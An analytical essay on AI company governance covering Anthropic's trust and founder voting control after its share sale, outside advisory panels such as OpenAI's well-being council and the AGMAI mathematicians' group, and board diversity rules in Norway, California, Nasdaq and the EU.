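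Everyone the trust has chosen has run a large company or its finances. The first was Jay Kreps, who co-founded the software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, who led Netflix for more than 25 years, followed in May 2025. Shah cited Hastings's leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined in February 2026. He had helped take General Motors public and served in the first Trump administration, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). In April 2026 the trust added Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug maker Novartis.

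Narasimhan's background is relevant to safety, since drug makers must convince regulators that a product is safe before selling it. Liddell's was more obviously useful for a company about to sell shares. Nobody outside the trust knows whom else it considered, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed over candidates more likely to object to a release.

Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority of the board, about a year before the deadline the company had set itself. The trust may have had the right to elect a majority long before. Longterm Wiki, which publishes automated readings of an older version of the charter, dates the last increase in the trust's rights to November 2024. If that is correct, the trust waited about 17 months to use that right in full.

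The majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. The trust still had the right to appoint a majority, but it had not replaced him by 7 October. The vacancy left three directors on each side, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

Outsiders also had trouble checking the count. Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell when it announced his appointment, so loops had to work it out by elimination.

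### What changed with the share sale

In September 2026 Anthropic asked shareholders to approve a special class of shares that would give the seven founders control of most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The prospectus followed on 26 October.

The holders of two shares now decide who sits on the board. The trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board. Founder LLC, a company belonging to the founders, holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of all the other directors. Neither share pays dividends or gives any other economic benefit.

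The founders' 50.1% of voting rights, held through Founder LLC, stays the same however many shares Anthropic issues or the founders sell (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*). Each founder still in the arrangement has one vote inside the LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the LLC decides by simple majority, four founders can outvote every other holder of ordinary shares. The founders also have a large financial interest in the company, since each owns roughly 240 million ordinary shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

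On paper the trust still elects four of the seven directors, but it elects only three of them directly, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. The other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Anthropic's statement that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors leaves room for this consent requirement.

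According to loops, the trust elected all four directors on its own before the sale. It therefore lost its free choice of the deciding director about seven months after Anthropic had announced the trust's majority. The 2023 promise is formally kept, because the seventh director is a Class T director, but whether it is kept in practice depends on how the committee uses its veto. If the committee rejects only clearly unsuitable candidates, little has changed. If it rejects candidates until the trust proposes someone the founders like, the trust will no longer control the board majority in practice.

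Anthropic did not change these terms before the listing. The amended prospectus of November kept the founders' 50.1% and the trust's rights but changed the price and size of the sale. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, after earlier planning to sell 825 million at $70 to $78 (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)).

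### Who wins a four-to-three vote

Suppose a model performs badly in a safety test and a director moves to delay its release. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the three directors elected directly by the trust support the motion and the three elected by shareholders oppose it.

| Situation | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh director supports the delay | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| Seventh director opposes it | 3 | 4 | No delay |
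| Seventh seat is vacant | 3 | 3 | No delay |
| Seventh supports it, but one of the trust's three opposes it | 3 | 4 | No delay |
| Seventh opposes it, but one shareholder-elected director supports it | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| Seventh opposes it, and both Amodeis abstain | 3 | 2 | Delay |

The trust's side needs the votes of all four of its directors unless it wins over a director from the other side. If each of the four has a 90% chance of supporting the delay and they decide independently, there is a 66% chance that all four support it. If the founders' veto produces a seventh director who is equally likely to go either way, that chance drops to 36%. The example shows how much depends on a single seat, though the numbers are only illustrative because real directors discuss decisions and influence one another.

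A vacancy in the seventh seat helps the founders because a tied motion to delay a release fails. If the chief executive can still break ties, as he could before the sale, the founders' side can also pass its own motions with three votes. This weakens the trust's position when it negotiates over the seventh director, because if it insists on a candidate the committee rejects, the seat stays empty and the founders keep the advantage.

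The last row matters if the board ever considers dismissing Dario Amodei. He and his sister would both have an obvious interest in the vote. If both abstained, the trust's three directors could dismiss him without the seventh director's vote. But if only he abstained and the seventh director backed him, the vote would tie three to three and the motion would fail.

The arrangement does help the seventh director's independence in one way. The trust cannot remove the director without the committee's consent, and if the trust's agreement is needed too, as the nomination process suggests, the founders cannot do so alone either. A director whom neither side can dismiss alone is freer than most to vote on the merits. The committee's veto resembles the British and Israeli systems, in which outside shareholders can block some of a controlling shareholder's choices, except that here the controlling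 side does the blocking.

### How Anthropic uses the controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority-independent board and an independent pay committee, and to leave nominations to independent directors. A controlled company is exempt from all three rules, but it must still have an independent audit committee.

Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. As the company's president, she could not count as independent. Without the exemption, she would have had to leave the committee by November 2027, because Nasdaq ordinarily gives companies up to a year after listing to make the committee fully independent.

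Anthropic qualifies as a controlled company because its trust has the authority to elect a majority of the board, according to UA.News, citing CNBC. That status exempts the company from the rule on nominations, which lets a founder sit on the nominating committee, and the committee can refuse the director who would complete the trust's majority. Anthropic created the trust to protect its mission from commercial pressure, but the trust's power over the board has ended up helping a founder influence the trust's own appointments.

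The exemption is lawful and Anthropic disclosed it, so using it is not gaming the independence rule. But Anthropic chose to use it, and could have filled the nominating committee with independent directors instead. The founders would still have controlled three seats through the Class F share.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The exemption doesn't affect it, because Nasdaq has no rule about such committees. The White House Accord commits Anthropic to having an "independent" board committee oversee its safety controls, but doesn't define "independent". Two of the seven directors are executives, so a safety committee that excluded both managers and investors would have to be mostly directors who owe their seats at least partly to the trust.

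Meta is in a similar position to Anthropic, since Mark Zuckerberg alone holds most of the votes. Elon Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. At both companies the person in control is also the chief executive, and no outside trust elects any of the directors. Alphabet's case is less clear because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have roughly half of the votes. Nasdaq treats shareholders as a group only if they have publicly filed a notice that they are acting as one, so two large holders who usually agree do not make a company controlled without that filing.

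### How stockholders can overrule the trust

Anthropic designed the trust so that a large enough majority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained seats. According to Longterm Wiki's reading of the older charter, it was 75% of the voting power until November 2025 and 85% after that. An alternative route depended on the founders' shares, so outside investors did not need to reach 85% if the founders supported them.

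loops examined the charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026 and found that it no longer seemed to contain such a clause. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Any power to dissolve the trust would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have constrained how the trust chose directors.

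The share sale changed the rules again. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Other employees receive a separate class of shares, Class E, which has no economic value and votes only on certain limited matters. The trust's security therefore now depends on whether the founders and staff agree, and the old figures of 75% and 85% are a poor guide to it.

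This gives employees a formal role in the kind of conflict that OpenAI went through in 2023, when its staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could vote with the founders against the trust. Most of them presumably own ordinary shares too, and stand to lose money if the trust's directors delay an important model. But many people joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they might refuse. The founders need the employees' votes, so they cannot override the trust alone.

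### Is the trust a real constraint?

The trust is a strong check on outside investors and a much weaker one on the founders. Nobody can take over Anthropic by buying its shares on the market, because public shareholders cannot outvote the trust or the Founder LLC. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that shareholders will have no voice and must trust seven founders to do the right thing. That is a fair complaint from an investor, but shareholders' lack of power partly serves the trust's purpose, because those who want faster releases cannot replace the directors who resist them.

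The case that the trust also constrains the founders starts with its three directors, whom it can replace if they stop doing their job. They take part in board discussions and can make the other directors explain their decisions. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees time to speak to those three directors. And Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up opportunities, even if that lowers the share price in the near term (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Putting this warning in a prospectus makes it harder for shareholders to complain when the company later does so.

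The trust's influence may also grow. The Class F share depends on founders staying, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left. According to KSL, the board will later become staggered, with only some directors up for election at a time. In Delaware, shareholders can remove directors of a staggered board only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. The change could therefore protect the trust's directors from shareholders but also make them harder for the trust to replace, depending on how Anthropic has drafted the charter.

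The argument that the trust is weak rests mostly on the powers it lacks. It cannot dismiss the chief executive or stop a release. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors can only try to remove them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". Even if the trust replaced all three directors it controls, it would be one vote short of a majority.

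The trust's record is not much help either, because there is no publicly known case in which it removed a director or its appointees outvoted the founders. That could mean the founders have behaved well, the two sides settled their disagreements in private, or the trust hasn't tried. Its vacancies are easier to judge. A trust that took its majority seriously would have had good reason to replace Kreps quickly in 2026, while it could still do so without the nominating committee's consent.

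Gadinis expects the listing itself to help, because a public company has to disclose more and answer more questions. Some of the most useful questions would be whom the trust nominated for the seventh seat, how long the nominating committee took, and whether it turned anyone down.

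## Expertise on outside advisory panels, and whether their advice is heard

Anthropic's trustees can ask outside experts about subjects the trustees don't know well. Companies do the same through standing advisory panels. These panels have no votes, so a panel is useful only if its members know something the company doesn't and managers ask them early enough to act on their advice.

A panel member has expertise for a particular decision if they can judge the evidence it depends on without relying on the company to interpret it, and would notice if important evidence were missing. Knowledge of a broad field such as health or AI is not enough. A child psychologist can judge a study of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers, but probably not a claim that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon.

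Neither eminence, which may come from an unrelated field, nor general business experience helps a panel member tell whether a safety test was sound. A famous member can still get the chief executive on the phone, and a former manager may know how bad news fails to reach senior management. But Schuett and colleagues note that reviewing a company's risk management takes very specific expertise, which most members of an ethics board lack. They also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board's work. A panel without the right knowledge could therefore do more harm than having no panel.

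### Theranos and its board of statesmen

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its device could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. By 2014 its directors included former US secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, a former defense secretary, two former senators, a retired general, a retired admiral and a former head of Wells Fargo. One of the senators, Bill Frist, had been a heart surgeon, and another director, William Foege, was an epidemiologist who had led the Centers for Disease Control, but none of the directors specialized in laboratory testing.

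The most important question before the board was whether the device gave accurate results. A specialist would have asked to see the same blood samples tested on the Theranos device and on standard machines. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked at the company, told him in 2014 that its quality checks were unreliable, but Shultz believed Holmes instead.

In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos was running most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. The company moved most of the statesmen on its board to a separate board of counselors, and in 2016 it formed a medical advisory board that included specialists in laboratory medicine. This was too late to save the business, which dissolved in 2018. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

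A director who understood blood tests could not have overruled Holmes, who held nearly all the votes, but could have demanded the comparison data and resigned if it never came. The Theranos directors' fame gave investors and customers a confidence in the device that none of those directors could justify. Theranos had not promised anyone a board of specialists, so it was not gaming a composition requirement.

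### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it was convening experts in youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction. They would advise on products, research and policy, while OpenAI would remain accountable for its choices.

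OpenAI introduced the members of its well-being council on 14 October. According to *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council's job is to advise, ask questions and help define "what healthy interactions with AI should look like for all ages". OpenAI had already consulted some members informally about parental controls, including how to word the message that tells parents their teenager may be in distress.

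The panel had eight members at first. David Bickham studies young people's use of social media, and Mathilde Cerioli works on how AI affects children's development. Munmun De Choudhury is a computer scientist who studies online technology and mental health. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary and David Mohr are psychologists who develop digital treatments, and Sara Johansen founded a digital mental health clinic at Stanford. Andrew Przybylski researches human behavior and technology. Robert Ross, a former pediatrician, ran a large health foundation and had advised a commission on OpenAI's nonprofit. By June 2026 OpenAI's page no longer listed Johansen and Przybylski, leaving six members, and it gave no reason for the change.

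On the day of the announcement, Ars Technica ran the headline *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the omission was striking because of the lawsuit. The council had some familiarity with the subject through De Choudhury, who has published research on signs of suicidal thoughts in social media posts. But detecting such signs in text is different from knowing how to respond to someone in danger.

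OpenAI's announcement assigned crisis intervention, among other fields, to a second group, the Global Physician Network, whose clinicians help shape the model's behavior and test its responses. This division is reasonable if the council sets broad aims and the clinicians handle specific cases. It works less well for decisions that involve both, such as whether to launch a product that could deepen a vulnerable user's attachment to a chatbot.

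The lack of a suicide prevention specialist is an example of the *missing discipline*, in which every member is a real expert but nobody knows one of the subjects the decision depends on. It is not a case of gaming, because OpenAI had not promised such a specialist and did have clinicians elsewhere. Nobody can spot this kind of gap from members' biographies without first listing the subjects the decision depends on.

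### The council's advice on erotic chats

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, a plan later known as "adult mode". He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. By then the council had met once, to introduce its members to the product teams.

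The plan raised at least four questions that call for expertise. The matching of members to questions below is the author's own.

| Question | Relevant field | Members who could judge the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do erotic chats make users emotionally dependent? | Psychology | Dennis-Tiwary, Mohr |
| How would they affect teenagers who get access? | Child and adolescent development | Bickham, Cerioli |
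| What happens to users who are already suicidal? | Suicide prevention | None fully; De Choudhury in part |
| How often does software mistake a minor for an adult? | Testing of age-detection systems | None fully; De Choudhury in part |

OpenAI told council members that it meant to proceed with adult mode despite their concerns, and then briefed them on it in January 2026. The members objected unanimously, though it is unclear from reports whether they voted formally. They warned that users could become unhealthily dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access adult mode. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports the same warning.

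The council therefore raised the danger of suicide even without a specialist. A specialist might have added more practical advice, such as which signs of crisis should end an erotic conversation or how a clinic would test that safeguard. Data also supported the members' worry about minors. At times the age-detection system classified about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had roughly 100 million underage users a week. If that error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would have been classified as adults.

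*Consultation after the decision* weakens even good advice. Once a chief executive has announced a product, managers who drop it have to admit a mistake in public, so advisers tend to discuss only details. The council's first known briefing on adult mode came about three months after Altman's post. OpenAI described the members as working with its product teams and mentioned no channel to the board. Schuett and colleagues think advisers reduce risk more easily when they can speak to directors, ideally through a risk committee. OpenAI has such a committee, the Safety and Security Committee, but has not said whether the council's warning reached it.

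In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode, citing other priorities but acknowledging internal concerns and technical problems. On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. Android Authority reported that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, which is close to what the council had warned about.

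It is unclear how much the council contributed to the reversal. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) counts advisers among those who pushed back, whereas heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that investors' criticism and internal resistance were decisive. A change of plan in January, right after the briefing, would have been stronger evidence of the council's influence. The council may have helped indirectly by giving worried employees an argument backed by outside advisers. The public learned of the warning from a newspaper rather than from OpenAI.

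### Two older panels with more freedom to speak

Outside advisers have sometimes had more public ways to disagree. Axon's AI ethics board, set up in 2018, published reports on policing technology. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature. The board's relationship with the company later broke down.

In the spring of 2022, most members of Axon's advisory board opposed even a limited police trial of drones armed with tasers. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, that May, Axon announced a much broader plan to station such drones in schools. The board had not had a chance to consider this plan, so accounts that Axon acted against its board's advice and accounts that it never asked for advice are both partly right. Axon paused the project within days, but most of the board resigned.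 The company replaced the board with a council that, according to Schuett and colleagues, gives feedback on a limited number of products with a focus on racial equity and ethics.

DeepMind, a British AI company owned by Google, appointed nine independent reviewers for its health business in 2016. The business's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients at risk of sudden kidney damage. The reviewers included a leading kidney specialist, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet* and a campaigner for patient safety. They could question staff and examine documents. They also had their own budget, which let them hire expertise the panel lacked, and they used it to have an outside firm test the app's security.

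The reviewers also arrived after the Royal Free hospital trust in London had agreed, in 2015, to share the records of about 1.6 million patients with DeepMind. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law in doing so. The reviewers published critical annual reports in 2017 and 2018, and the second raised concerns about DeepMind's relationship with Google and the power DeepMind could gain over its customers in the health service. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the Streams team, and the panel ended. DeepMind said that a panel designed for a British business did not suit a global one.

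| | Axon's ethics board | DeepMind Health's reviewers | OpenAI's Expert Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | The company | The company | The company |
| Pay | Yearly and meeting fees | None in the first year | Not disclosed |
| Access | Products that Axon brought to it | Staff, documents and a budget for outside work | Briefings and meetings with product teams |
| Public reports | Yes | Yes, yearly | None known |
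| End | Mass resignation, 2022 | Google's reorganization, 2018 | Still listed in June 2026, with six members |

The DeepMind reviewers had the best tools of the three panels, but their panel depended just as much as the others on the company's willingness to keep it. Axon's board also had little protection. Its members had some leverage because they could resign together, and the public learned from their departures what it would not have learned from a confidential objection. Members can use that leverage only once, though, and doing so leaves the company without its best-informed critics.

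### Mathematicians who declined to be OpenAI's panel

In September 2026 OpenAI approached several mathematicians about creating an external advisory board. One of its unreleased models was solving research problems at a pace that had surprised the company's own mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The mathematicians OpenAI approached proposed an independent group instead. According to AGMAI's document of the same title, OpenAI agreed, and the mathematicians invited the other members themselves and offered advice to any AI company whose models affect mathematics. The nine members are unpaid and publish their recommendations. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group.

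AGMAI's nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, all winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, and all nine can judge how mathematicians should present and check a proof. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that members had signed nothing that limited their public statements beyond "the obvious confidentiality requirements". He acknowledged that AI companies could ignore the group's advice, and he expected them to use its words for publicity. He joined because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about the companies' conduct if they refused to say how to improve it. In a comment below the post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that this would help, since the companies could easily have hired mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards. Hired mathematicians, however, would have been less free to criticize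 the companies in public.

OpenAI formed an advisory group, AGMAI, to help with releasing its mathematical results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, reported that the group would not advise on how quickly the company should advance its internal mathematical research. This is an example of the *narrow question*, where a panel has the knowledge to judge a larger decision but the company asks it only about a smaller one. The group could still give unsolicited advice, and it did. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

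A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Because the group had published its advice, outsiders could compare the two.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Results came from an unreleased model |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository |
| Disclose the model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing power, but no prompts or model name |
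| Have a computer check the proofs as far as possible | Many checked, with more to follow |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on the problems attempted |

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* provides the details on disclosure, citing *Scientific American* on the missing prompts. International Business Times also reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes the computer-checked proofs.

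OpenAI followed several of the requests about presentation but not the first request. The model had solved many of the problems before the group gave its advice, so we cannot tell from the release whether OpenAI will test fewer problems in future. The company also had only a week to find another host, and said it was still exploring community-run alternatives. Withholding the prompts is harder to excuse, because OpenAI could have published them without a new institution.

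OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice, and it linked to the recommendations. That was true, but a reader who did not follow the link could think the group had approved the release. The group had not endorsed the results. The Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of overlooking the central premise of the group's position, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The association is hardly neutral, since its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, but anyone can check this claim against the published text.

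A company can *use members' names in publicity* without making a false statement, by announcing that it consulted distinguished people and leaving out what they advised. The public then gives the product some of the trust it has in the advisers. Some newspapers reported that OpenAI had formed the group, although its members had turned down that arrangement.

### Panels at other developers

Most of the outside panels that other AI developers have announced since 2024 advise on particular markets or on AI's effects on society.

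| Panel | Members | Stated remit |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's advisory group (2024) | Four technology entrepreneurs and investors | AI and other technology products |
| Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council (2025) | Academic economists | AI's effects on work and the economy |
| Anthropic's Higher Education Advisory Board (2025) | University leaders, chaired by a former president of Yale | Use of Claude in teaching and research |
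| Anthropic's national security council (2025) | Former senators and defense, intelligence and nuclear officials | Government uses of AI |

Anthropic's economists fit their remit closely. The former officials on its national security council are eminent and know what agencies need, but that experience doesn't by itself qualify them to judge whether a model is reliable enough for intelligence work. The members of Meta's group had general business experience, which suits advice on products but is little evidence of expertise in safety. Within about a year, Meta had also recruited three of the group's four members, two as board members and one as an employee.

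The stated subject of these four panels is never the release of new models. For expertise on releases, developers tend to turn to their own staff and to outside organizations that test models directly. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for on-site work, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessors can look for evidence themselves, while a panel usually has to judge what the company shows it. But an organization that tests for deceptive behavior may have no special knowledge of how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager, so assessors cannot replace a panel on well-being.

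### The case for confidential, non-binding advice

Companies have good reasons for keeping some advice private. They cannot show outsiders an unreleased product if every discussion becomes public, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help people misuse it. Advisers may also speak more bluntly in private. If the press reports every disagreement, managers have a reason to ask fewer questions or pick more agreeable advisers. The research on friendly boards suggests a similar effect among directors.

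The argument for leaving advice non-binding is that OpenAI's managers work on ChatGPT full time and answer for the results, whereas members of its well-being council meet occasionally and know only part of the business. Psychologists who could veto a product would also be deciding questions of engineering, law and personal freedom on which they have no special authority. Altman defended adult mode by saying that OpenAI is not "the elected moral police of the world", and the same could be said of the eight researchers the company picked for the council.

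These are strong arguments against publishing everything and against a general veto, but they do not justify publishing the members' names while keeping their conclusions secret. A company that wants privacy for its advisers could choose not to advertise them. If it cites them to reassure the public, it should let them say whether they agreed.

The mathematicians' group and DeepMind's reviewers suggest that panel members can see unpublished results or patients' records in confidence and still report publicly which questions they considered and what they recommended. A company could also keep the final decision but commit to answering recommendations in writing by a fixed date. Managers may respond with boilerplate, and a company under pressure can disband the panel, as happened to DeepMind's reviewers. But having to answer the well-being council in writing in January 2026 would at least have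 obliged OpenAI to explain, before the launch, how it meant to protect the minors its software mistook for adults.

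## Diversity rules, what they count and how companies have met them

A panel can cover every discipline it needs and still consist of people with similar careers and opinions. Critics of such a panel usually ask for more diversity, but the word refers to several properties, and rules tend to count the ones that are easiest to see.

### What a rule counts and what it is for

| Diversity of | Usual aim | What a rule can count | How a good count can miss the aim |
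|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and ethnicity | Fair access to influential posts | Seats that women or minorities hold | A few people hold many of the seats |
| Discipline | Wider knowledge | Fields of study or work | Nobody knows the subject of the decision |
| Opinion | Less uniform judgment | Party membership, published views | Members differ on everything except the question at hand |

A count that suits one aim can be a poor measure of another. Three men and three women of different ethnic backgrounds, all former product managers at the same company, would do well on access but badly on knowledge. A lawyer, a nurse and an economist who are all white men would do well on knowledge but badly on access.

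Uniform judgment is a problem because a group corrects its members' mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose five members each estimate the chance that a model will cause serious harm, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors, the typical error of their average is 10 × √((1 + 4ρ)/5). That is 4.5 points if the errors are unrelated, 6.0 if ρ is 0.2, and 9.2 if ρ is 0.8, which is hardly better than one person's estimate. A rule about sex or ethnicity improves the group's estimate only if it lowers ρ, and people of different backgrounds who trained in the same place may share the same errors.

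Official texts often give several aims for a diversity rule. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2381* (2022), on women in boardrooms, aims first at equal opportunity, but also at better decisions, more innovation and higher growth. It is hard to say whether a company that serves one of these aims and neglects the rest has gamed the rule.

### Norway's 40% quota

At the end of 2005, Norway gave its public limited companies two years to fill about 40% of their board seats with women or face liquidation. Women's share of the seats rose from 5% in 2001 to 40% in 2008, according to Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn's *Does gender-balancing the board reduce firm value?*

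Researchers disagree about how many companies escaped the quota by becoming private limited companies, which it did not cover. Bøhren and Staubo (2014), in *Does Mandatory Gender Balance Work?*, found that half of the companies changed to an exempt form, and that those with few women directors were more likely to do so. Eckbo and colleagues found no significant evidence that the quota caused such changes. In a summary on LexBlog, they argue that changing form would have been fairly simple, so companies that stayed cannot have found the quota very costly. Companies also change form after takeovers or when they leave the stock exchange, so the dispute is about how many would have changed anyway. A company that changed form to avoid the quota would have defeated the law's purpose without claiming to comply.

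Another complaint was about the "golden skirts", a nickname for women who held many directorships. Seierstad and Opsahl (2011), in *For the Few Not the Many?*, found that the quota had created a small elite of very well-connected women directors. Ten women with four seats each produce the same count as 40 women with one seat each, but give fewer women access to boards. The finding is weaker evidence that qualified women were scarce, since companies may have preferred candidates they already knew. Eckbo and colleagues looked for signs of scarcity in how often women directors left and how well connected they were, but found none.

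The quota's effect on company value is the most disputed. Ahern and Dittmar (2012), in *The Changing of the Boards*, reported that share prices fell when the government announced the quota and that company values fell substantially over the following years. They attributed this to younger and less experienced boards. Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation effects of Norway's board gender-quota law revisited*, found no statistically significant effect. They objected that share prices of companies in one country move together, so a fall in a hundred of them on the same day is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent falls. The financial crisis also arrived just as the quota took effect. These objections are convincing against the claim of a large loss, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small loss or gain.

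Shareholder value was not the main purpose of Norway's law. *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?* (Bertrand, Black, Jensen and Lleras-Muney, 2019) found that the women who joined boards after the reform were better qualified than the women before them, and that the pay gap between men and women on boards narrowed. It found no clear benefit for other women in the same companies. Norway's experience therefore does not support the European directive's premise that more women on boards will help close the wider gaps in employment and pay.

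### California's law and Nasdaq's disclosure rule

California's Senate Bill 826, passed in 2018, required listed companies headquartered in the state to have at least one woman on their boards by the end of 2019. By the end of 2021, a board of five needed two women and a board of six or more needed three, according to Shearman & Sterling's *California Superior Court Strikes Down Director Diversity Mandate* (2022). Fines could reach $300,000, but the National Law Review reports that the state never imposed one.

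On 13 May 2022, after a 28-day trial, a Los Angeles judge ruled that California's women on boards law violated the equal protection clause of the state constitution. The ruling blocked enforcement of the entire law, and the state said it would appeal (Milstead 2022, *California Trial Court Strikes Down Women on Boards Law*). Six weeks earlier, another judge had struck down a companion law on directors from "underrepresented communities".

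The state defended the law partly by citing its effects on companies and the economy, but the judge found the studies on governance and performance "inconclusive" (Wilson Sonsini's *Court Rules Against California's Mandated Board Diversity for Second Time*). In response to the ruling, California's secretary of state said the law was meant "not to remove men from the boardroom" but to make room for qualified women whom companies had excluded (Workforce Bulletin's *Another California Board Diversity Statute Struck Down in Court* (2022)).

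Some evidence suggests that the law served that aim. *Continuity and Change on Corporate Boards* (2026) found that the law and campaigns by the three largest American asset managers especially benefited women who had never sat on a board before. But these women joined under the current chief executive, unless the company has changed chief executives since, and research on co-option suggests that directors who join during a chief executive's tenure monitor less closely.

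Nasdaq's disclosure rule required companies to publish figures on their directors' sex, race and sexual orientation, and to have at least two "diverse" directors or explain why they did not. Usually, one had to identify as a woman and the other as a member of a racial minority or as LGBTQ+. Foreign and smaller companies could meet the target with two women, and boards with five or fewer members needed only one diverse director. Nasdaq called these targets "aspirational diversity objectives" and offered a free recruiting service to companies that fell short.

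A company could comply by explaining why it had not met the target, and Nasdaq did not intend to judge the quality of the explanation. A board that wrote "we choose the best candidates regardless of background" would have complied without changing anything. Directors reported their own categories, as they did under California's law, so companies did not have to classify them, but no outsider checked the count.

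The rule's aim was also unclear. Nasdaq wanted more diverse boards and expected them to improve governance, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the rule because large investors wanted the information. On 11 December 2024, nine of the Fifth Circuit's 17 judges annulled the approval in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. They held that securities law exists mainly to prevent fraud, manipulation and speculation and to protect competition, and that the SEC had not connected directors' race or sex with any of these aims. They did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. According to The Texas Lawbook, the dissenting judges replied that Nasdaq is a private business, so competition among exchanges would show whether it had misjudged what investors and companies wanted. Nasdaq did not seek further review.

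Nasdaq's rule gave companies until the end of 2025 to have two diverse directors or explain why they did not, according to Fenwick's *Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules Struck Down by Fifth Circuit* (2024). The Fifth Circuit struck down the rule a year before that deadline, so it was never fully tested.

### The European deadline of June 2026

The European Union required each member state to choose one of two targets for listed companies to meet by 30 June 2026. The underrepresented sex must hold either at least 40% of non-executive board seats or at least 33% of all board seats. Small and medium-sized companies are exempt.

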